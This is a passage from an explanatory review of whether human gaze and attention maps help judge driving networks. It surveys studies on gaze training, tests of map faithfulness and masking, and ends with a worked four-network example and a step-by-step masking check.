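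Motion is a useful hint in Atari games because moving objects are usually the important ones. On a road, everything in the image moves when the car does, so motion maps might help a driving network less. Still, a network can benefit considerably from a map that contains no human gaze data.

Saran and colleagues also tested an older two-branch design that, like the driving network of Makrigiorgos and colleagues, adds a gaze-masked image to the ordinary one. With 300 minutes of data, it scored 52% higher than plain imitation. When both branches received the ordinary image, the gain was still 28%, so about half of the original gain came from the larger network. Extra layers may also explain part of the driving network's improvement.

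One Atari result does favour gaze. When the team printed the player's previous action on the screen as a false cue, plain imitation lost 48% of its score on average and the gaze-trained networks lost 34%. The team did not repeat this test with motion maps, so it is unclear whether gaze was needed for the smaller loss.

### Replacing gaze with objects

In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained CIL++, a driving network with three cameras and a transformer, using marks from a simulator instead of human gaze. The simulator marked the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road edges within 20 or 40 metres. Their loss is the KL divergence between these marks and the attention weights in the transformer's last layer. The network needs the marks only during training.

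| Training data | Test town | Driving score without marks | Driving score with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours, one town | New town | 60.45 ± 4.60 | 85.67 ± 7.84 |
| 14 hours, marks with added errors | New town | 60.45 ± 4.60 | 80.36 ± 6.88 |
| 55 hours, six towns | Known town, new weather | 36.46 ± 4.03 | 58.23 ± 4.71 |

The improvement is much larger than the improvements from gaze, and it shrank only slightly when the team added errors to the marks. With just four hours of training data, the share of routes the car finished rose from 16% to 65%. The results can't be ranked against those of Biswas and colleagues, because the networks and routes differ and Porres and colleagues had marks for every frame of 14 or 55 hours of driving. The margins of error come from repeating the test drives with different traffic, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the team retrained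 the network.

The marks include lane markings and road edges, which drivers use but seldom look at directly. This makes the marks closer to a list of what a driver needs to know about than to a record of where a driver looks. Porres and colleagues did not compare their maps with gaze, so it is unknown whether the better driving came with closer agreement.

They noticed that CIL++ could drive perfectly while its attention maps were impossible for a person to interpret. In one scene, a pedestrian approaches the car's path, and both the original network and the guided one brake correctly, but only the guided network's map clearly picks out the objects in the scene. An engineer who compared the two maps with a driver's gaze might well have rejected the original network, even though it had braked correctly.

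### Better diagnoses from worse maps

Medical images allow a stricter test, because an expert can mark the region that contains the evidence. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected that a network would perform better on new images if its saliency map matched the marked region.

They built false cues into two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training images came from one hospital collection. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from the same direction. They reversed both patterns in the test images, so a network that relied on the hospital or the direction would usually be wrong.

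The team then tried several ways to make the network ignore everything outside the marked region. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises the network if its features change. This resembles half of Biswas and colleagues' loss, but uses expert marks instead of gaze. GradMask penalises large gradients outside the region. A third method simply trains on the shuffled images.

In the table, AUC is the chance that the network gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one. The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) between the marked region and a gradient-based map. All figures are averages over ten trained networks.

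| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

On the pneumonia images, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The overlap also fell with two other ways of making the map, so the choice of map doesn't explain the drop. On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but training on shuffled images gave the best diagnoses and barely changed the overlap.

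The two measures did rise together in an artificial task, where the network had to tell one cross from two and the false cue was a small box in a corner of the picture. Like the brake light on the dashboard, the box was separate from the real evidence. The direction of an X-ray, by contrast, affects the whole picture, including the lungs, so a map can't show whether the network is using it. Viviano and colleagues also suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the marked region and then respond to similar patterns outside it.

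They caution that their samples were small, their false cues were strong, and results may differ in other fields. The gains also depended on the images used for tuning. When the tuning images had the same false cue as the training images, ActDiff did slightly worse on pneumonia than ordinary training (0.33 against 0.37). An engineer who tries such a method on driving would therefore need tuning scenes in which the suspected false cue is absent or misleading.

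### The wrong regions as a control

If human attention helps a network by directing it to the right places, directing it to the wrong ones should make it perform worse. Researchers have tested this with models that answer questions about pictures. *Taking a HINT* (2019) trained such a model to be sensitive to the regions people considered important. The overlap between the model's attention and human attention rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and the paper attributes better results on new kinds of questions to this improved grounding.

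*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) repeated the training with the human maps inverted, so the regions people cared about least counted as most important. Over five runs, accuracy was within 0.3% of that achieved with the real maps. A similar method gave the same result. The improvement evidently did not require the model to attend to relevant regions, and may have come from the extra loss reducing overfitting.

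None of the driving studies trained a network on inverted gaze maps, which are dark where drivers looked and bright elsewhere. This test would be easy to add because it needs no new recordings. If a network's driving improved as much with maps that were dark on the pedestrian and bright on the sky as with the original maps, an engineer could rule out the network's attention to the pedestrian as the reason.

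A map can also change without any change in performance. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained image classifiers to produce maps whose bright areas lay along the edges of the picture. Earlier work had shown that this technique need not reduce accuracy. Nobody would train a driving network this way by accident, but the example shows that a network's map need not track its decisions.

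### Choosing between two networks

There is some evidence that better networks attend more as people do. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) followed networks as they learned Atari games by trial and error, without gaze data. As training progressed, the networks' attention generally became more like human players'. Saran and colleagues found, in all six games they compared, that the attention maps of trained networks matched human gaze from the same game better than gaze from other games.

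These results suggest that learning a task brings a network's attention closer to a person's. The engineer, however, has to choose between two fully trained networks. A network at the start of training differs from a fully trained one in almost every respect, so agreement with human gaze could distinguish those two and still fail to distinguish between two fully trained networks.

The success of gaze training helps with only part of her problem. When training on gaze improves driving, as it probably did in the best-controlled comparison by Biswas and colleagues, it supports the assumption that drivers tend to look at things that matter. But the network with the higher agreement score hasn't necessarily learned more about those things. Agreement is also less useful as a check after gaze training, because the training itself shapes the map. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models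 for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), for example, a robot's attention was concentrated when it was trained with real gaze and diffuse when it was trained with gaze spread evenly over the image.

To test this properly, researchers would train perhaps 20 driving networks of the same design on the same drives, without gaze data and from different random starting points. They would then measure how closely each network's attention matched drivers' gaze at moments such as a pedestrian stepping out, and count how often the network handled similar moments safely in a simulator. If the networks that matched drivers better also had fewer collisions, the engineer could use agreement to choose between her two networks. Without such a result, she should choose by how they drive, and use any mismatch with gaze to decide which scenes to test them in first.

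## Tests of whether the map shows what the network relies on

Driving tests can show the engineer which of her two networks brakes in time for a pedestrian, but not whether it braked because of the pedestrian. A faithful map would help her find out. Researchers have tested maps by asking people whether they look right, which measures how plausible they are, and by altering the image and checking whether the network's output changes, which tests how faithful they are.

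### Ratings by people

Xia and colleagues showed people two maps of the same clip and had them choose one. People chose the laboratory viewers' gaze over the real driver's in 71% of trials, and a gaze predictor's map over the laboratory gaze in 41%. Xia and colleagues call the predictions nearly indistinguishable from human gaze. That is a little generous, because 41% is outside the 45% to 55% range that guessing would usually have produced over the 462 trials, if the choices were independent. The comparison with the real driver matters more to the engineer. The real driver was handling the traffic at the time, so raters who rejected that driver's map were applying their own idea of how a good driver looks around. Xia and colleagues accept that the result doesn't make laboratory maps better in general.

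Palazzi and colleagues took 400 clips of 40 seconds from DR(eye)VE and blurred each one according to a single map, which was the driver's recorded gaze, the output of a gaze predictor, or the average gaze map. The blur increased with distance from the place the map marked, to imitate the fovea. Fifty students with at least three years' driving experience watched five clips each and judged whether the attention in each clip came from a human driver. About 55% of the 250 answers were right.

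Palazzi and colleagues describe this score as close to chance, which is accurate for 250 answers. But if the three kinds of clip were equally common and all counted towards the score, answering "no" every time would have scored 67%. The participants must often have mistaken an artificial map for a real driver's gaze, or the reverse.

Neither of these gaze predictors drives, so there was no driving decision for their maps to explain, yet many people found both predictors' maps convincing. The engineer would therefore learn very little about why the car braked from a high rating of her network's map.

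### What makes people trust an explanation

A rating might still be useful if people lowered it on learning that a map was unfaithful. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants decided whether to recommend image classifiers, including one that distinguished two lung conditions in chest X-rays. For each classifier, they saw an X-ray with a highlighted area and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The score was supposed to measure how often a simple model based on the explanation gave the same output as the real classifier on slightly altered images.

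Han and colleagues made up both the highlights and the scores, which let them combine the two freely. They drew the highlights by hand, on either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant one, and set the scores very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). They told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend), and the table shows how much each change in the explanation raised the average answer.

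| Change in the explanation | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight moves to the relevant area, high faithfulness score | 0.23 | 1.81 |
| Highlight moves to the relevant area, low faithfulness score | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Faithfulness score rises, relevant area highlighted | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness score rises, irrelevant area highlighted | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The doctors responded mainly to whether the highlight was in the right place. Even when the score marked the explanation as unfaithful, moving the highlight to the relevant area raised their answer by more than a point. One doctor wrote that a matching heat map was "more important than any F value stats". They may have given the score some weight when the highlight was right, but the 0.82 difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

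Han and colleagues conclude that people without expert knowledge rely on the faithfulness score instead. The evidence for this is weak, since none of the differences in the students' X-ray results was significant. The finding about experts is stronger, and the team found it again when they repeated the test with students they had taught to tell male butterflies from female ones. Nobody has run this study on driving, but nearly everyone who reviews a driving network's maps can drive. The engineer and her colleagues are therefore probably in the doctors' position, and they may approve a map that is bright on the pedestrian whatever its score.

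### Masking parts of the image

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested whether the regions a steering network attended to affected its output. They masked each region with a high attention weight, ran the network again, and kept only the regions whose removal changed the output.

The procedure starts from the attention map, so it can remove a false highlight but can't add a region the map missed. If the engineer's map highlighted the pedestrian but the network ignored her, the test would reveal the false highlight. But the test would not show why the network braked if it was responding to the car ahead and the map was dark there.

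Two related tests score a whole map. In the deletion test, the analyst removes parts of the image in order, from the brightest on the map to the dimmest, and records how fast the network's confidence falls. In the insertion test, the analyst starts with an empty image, adds the parts in the same order, and records how fast the confidence rises. A map scores well if removing or adding a small area changes the confidence a lot.

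Neither test depends on how the map was made, so researchers can also apply them to a map of human attention. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for two kinds of network and got opposite results.

The first kind classified ImageNet photographs of objects such as harps and lemons. The human maps were less faithful to these classifiers than maps made with Grad-CAM, so the classifiers were evidently using features that people did not look at. The second kind detected objects in driving scenes. Liu and colleagues trained two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on 69,400 images from BDD100K and used 320 others for the comparison. An eye tracker recorded people's gaze as they looked for cars, trucks and buses in the 320 images. One half of the images was viewed by 49 people and the other half by 27.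 In most comparisons, the human maps were more faithful to the detectors than the standard gradient-based maps were. The exception was the deletion test on Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues distrust that result because this detector's gradient maps consist of scattered fragments, which can distort the deletion score.

People who knew nothing about a detector could produce a better map of it than a calculation on its own activations and gradients. This is partly because they had the same job as the detector, and most of the evidence for a car is in the pixels of the car. The gradient maps of these detectors were also poor, with noise and grid-like patterns. When the engineer's network map disagrees with gaze, the map may therefore be at fault rather than the network.

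This result doesn't apply directly to driving. The participants were searching still pictures for vehicles, which is much simpler than driving. A detector's output also concerns an object in a known place, whereas a braking command could depend on anything in the image.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether, across images, the gradient maps that looked more like human attention were more faithful. The correlation was 0.18 for YOLO and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN in the insertion test, and slightly below zero for both in the deletion test. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation, so agreement with human attention is almost no help in deciding whether to believe the map for a particular frame.

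They then adjusted eight numbers that control how a map is drawn, such as how much to smooth it, until the maps resembled human attention as closely as possible. The network stayed the same. On YOLO, the correlation with human attention rose from 0.36 to 0.69 and the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.084. Smoothing alone achieved 0.67 and 0.081, so nearly all the improvement came from blurring a speckled map. The amount of blur was fitted to human attention, but an analyst might have found a suitable amount without human data. On the ImageNet classifiers, adjusting all eight numbers made the maps resemble human attention more closely but, in most cases, made them slightly less faithful.

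### Attention trained on human marks

These tests are cleaner with text models, because a researcher can remove one word at a time. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a network to judge whether one party in a sentence feels positively or negatively about another. Annotators had marked the words that showed the feeling. They added a loss for the KL divergence between the annotators' marks and the network's attention weights, much as some driving studies do with gaze.

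On MPQA, a collection of sentences, the extra loss raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7%. In about 700 comparisons, people judged the trained attention maps better 34.7% of the time and the untrained ones better 18.0% of the time, and the rest were ties.

To test faithfulness, the team masked each word in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the network's confidence. They then ranked the words from highest to lowest attention weight. The word that mattered most ranked 17th on average, and the words above it held 69% of the attention, compared with an expected 50% for a random order. The training had made the network more accurate and the map more convincing, but the map was worse than a random one at identifying that word.

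The same method also worked on a second collection, GFBF, whose sentences describe one thing helping or harming another. The figures below are for sentences the network classified correctly.

| Attention on GFBF | Average place of the most influential word | Attention on words above it |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on human marks | 8.5 | 78% |
| Trained on 100 marked examples | 2.1 | 12% |
| Trained on all marked examples | 2.0 | 10% |

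This supports a common reply to critics of attention maps, that attention can be faithful in some models even if it isn't in all. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the marks made the difference. Those in GFBF averaged fewer than two words, while those in MPQA averaged more than four and often included words the network didn't need. If they are right, gaze may be a poor training signal for faithful attention, because a typical gaze spot is more like the long marks than the short ones, covering the pedestrian, some of the stripes and part of the kerb.

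Another reply is to build the network so that its decision can depend only on what the map selects. One component selects part of the input, and a second decides from that part alone, so the second cannot respond to a car that was left out. The hard-masked driving network of Makrigiorgos and colleagues comes close to this design, since everything outside the predicted gaze is black.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that even this design can mislead, because the pattern of the selection may itself reveal the answer. They took three text models built this way and tried to predict each model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time, they were right 35% to 42% of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models used the pattern, but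 nothing in the design prevents it.

The selecting component may also make the decision itself, based on one part of the input, and then pass on a different part. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review whose writer praises a history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. A selector trained to imitate human marks could reach a negative verdict because of the word "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed", which leads the second component to the same verdict. In a car, the selector could respond to the brake lights of the vehicle ahead and then highlight a pedestrian. The second component would brake for the pedestrian, and the map would correctly show everything that component received. To find the real cause, the engineer would have to mask the brake lights in the original image, before the selector processes it.

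### The objection that masked images are unnatural

A road scene with a black rectangle in it is unlike anything in a driving network's training data. If the network brakes less when a rectangle covers the pedestrian, the cause may be the rectangle itself rather than the loss of the pedestrian. Liu and colleagues filled deleted areas with random colours and started their insertion test from a black image, and neither looks like a street. Greydanus and colleagues used a blur, which alters the image less, but a blurred pedestrian is still an upright shape at the edge of the road, and the network might brake for that too.

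An engineer can reduce the problem in several ways. In a simulator, she can delete the pedestrian and render the frame again, which gives a natural picture of an empty crossing. With recorded video, she can fill the space with road and kerb using image-editing software. She can also repeat the test with two different fillings and trust only the effects that appear with both. Zhong and colleagues replaced a masked word with a symbol for "unknown word". They had already replaced 6% of words with that symbol during training, so such inputs were not new to their network. A team could likewise cover random patches of road images during training, although they would then be testing a slightly different network.

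Masking can also make a region seem *less* important than it is. Suppose the network brakes if it detects either a pedestrian on the crossing or a car stopping ahead, and both are present. Masking only one of them changes nothing, because the other is still enough to trigger braking. The network stops braking only if the engineer masks both. Before concluding that the network ignored the pedestrian, the engineer should mask the pedestrian together with the other likely causes, or add the pedestrian to a frame of an empty crossing and check whether the network starts to brake.

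### Circular evidence

A match between a network's map and drivers' gaze is informative only if it would have been less likely had the network relied on something else. Gaze training can make a match likely in either case. Suppose drivers look at a pedestrian and, without gaze training, 90% of networks that rely on the pedestrian have maps that match gaze, as do 30% of networks that don't. A match then triples the odds that a network relies on the pedestrian. If gaze training raises those figures to 95% and 90%, a match raises the odds by only about 6%.

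Banayeeanzade and colleagues display activation maps for GABRIL, whose loss trained those same maps to match gaze. The maps show that this training had its intended effect on the activations, but not how the rest of the network uses them.

Biswas and colleagues used the same kind of blur for training and scoring, so their case is less clear-cut. A blur-based map measures changes in the output, so it is better evidence of reliance than a map of activations. But training may have made the network sensitive to blur where people look, which is not quite the same as making it sensitive to a pedestrian. Removing the pedestrian from the simulated scene would have been a more independent test.

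Choosing a map-making method because its maps agree with human gaze can introduce circularity, even without any gaze training. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) ranked five ways of making maps for text models by how well the maps agreed with gaze. They wanted to test whether gaze could replace hand-marked answers as a standard of comparison, and the two often gave similar rankings. But both are standards of plausibility, and Brandl and colleagues cite earlier work in which closer agreement with gaze did not necessarily make maps more faithful.

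An engineer who makes five maps of her network and keeps the one that best matches gaze cannot then offer the match as evidence about the network. She might also discard a better map. In a study by Brandl and colleagues, models had to find the answer to a question in a short text. Maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation picked out the words of the correct answer with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.96, compared with about 0.6 to 0.7 for people's gaze. People have to look at many other words to find the answer, so a map that concentrated on the answer alone would have scored lower on similarity to their gaze.

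### Four networks at one crossing

The engineer needs to know about agreement and reliance separately, as an invented example shows. Four networks process the same frame, in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb while the car ahead slows down. Drivers look at the pedestrian. Each network outputs a braking command between 0 (none) and 1 (full), and all four output 0.80 for this frame.

The engineer covers the pedestrian with a realistic patch of empty road and runs each network again. She then restores the pedestrian and alters a control region of the same size elsewhere in the image. If *f* is the braking command, $x_G$ the frame with the gazed region masked and $x_C$ the frame with the control region masked, a simple measure of reliance is

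$$R = f(x_C) - f(x_G)$$

This is the fall in braking caused by removing the pedestrian, minus the fall caused by altering any patch of that size. Both falls are measured from the command for the original frame, so that command cancels out.

| Network | Map bright on the pedestrian? | Braking, pedestrian masked | Braking, control masked | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
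| B | Yes | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| C | No | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| D | No | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.01 |

**Network A**'s map highlights the pedestrian, as the drivers' gaze does. The network does rely on the pedestrian, so the map is accurate on this point and the network brakes for a sound reason in this frame.

Network B has an equally convincing map, but removing the pedestrian hardly changes its braking. When the engineer also masks the car ahead, the braking falls to 0.10. Either cue alone might have been enough to make the network brake, so she restores the pedestrian and masks only the car. The braking stays at 0.10 with the pedestrian in full view, so network B would have hit the pedestrian if there had been no car ahead.

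**Network C** has a map that is bright on the kerb and dark on the pedestrian, yet the network barely brakes when she is removed from the frame. The map is unfaithful, but the network is as sound as network A in this frame. Someone who judged the network by how well its map agrees with human gaze would have rejected it.

Network D's map is bright on the crossing's stripes. Removing the pedestrian doesn't change the network's braking, but removing the stripes reduces it to 0.12. The map's disagreement with driver gaze correctly indicated that the network was relying on the stripes instead of the pedestrian.

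Agreement with gaze separates A and B from C and D, but the engineer needs to separate A and C from B and D. If she judged the maps as the doctors judged their X-rays, she would approve A and B. The four kinds are unlikely to be equally common, and where most networks are like A or D, agreement is a fair guide. She could use the masking test to find out whether most of her networks are like A or D.

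### The check in order

The human maps that Liu and colleagues tested did well without any input from the detectors. The engineer can likewise use gaze as a list of places to mask, without a network map.

1. **Mask the gazed region.** She should take the gaze from the second or two before the action and mask one object at a time, using outlines like those in G-W3DA. Masking the pedestrian and leaving the stripes shows which of the two the network uses, which a highlighted area cannot do. If the network receives several cameras or several past frames, she has to mask the pedestrian in all of them.

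2. **Mask an equal control region.** It should have the same area as the pedestrian and, as far as possible, similar contrast and a similar distance from the centre of the image. A patch of plain sky would be too easy a comparison. One control may happen to cover something important, so ten are better than one. If the braking changes a great deal for most of them, the network is reacting to the alteration itself, and she needs a more natural filling.

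3. **Compare the changes in the output.** If the ten controls lower the braking by between 0 and 0.05 and masking the pedestrian lowers it by 0.65, the network relies on her. If masking her lowers it by 0.04, there is no sign that it does, and the engineer should look for a second cue that could be sustaining the braking. For steering, she should compare the size of the change, since it can go in either direction.

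4. **Repeat this on critical frames.** She should choose them by what happened on the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and not by where people looked. The best frames come just before the car begins to brake. Once it is braking, a network that receives the car's recent motion can simply carry on, and masking the pedestrian will have little effect even if she was the original reason. The engineer should also report each frame and not only the average. An average *R* of 0.3 could mean moderate reliance everywhere, or strong reliance in half the frames and none in the other half, and she would want to find out what the pedestrians in the second half had in common.
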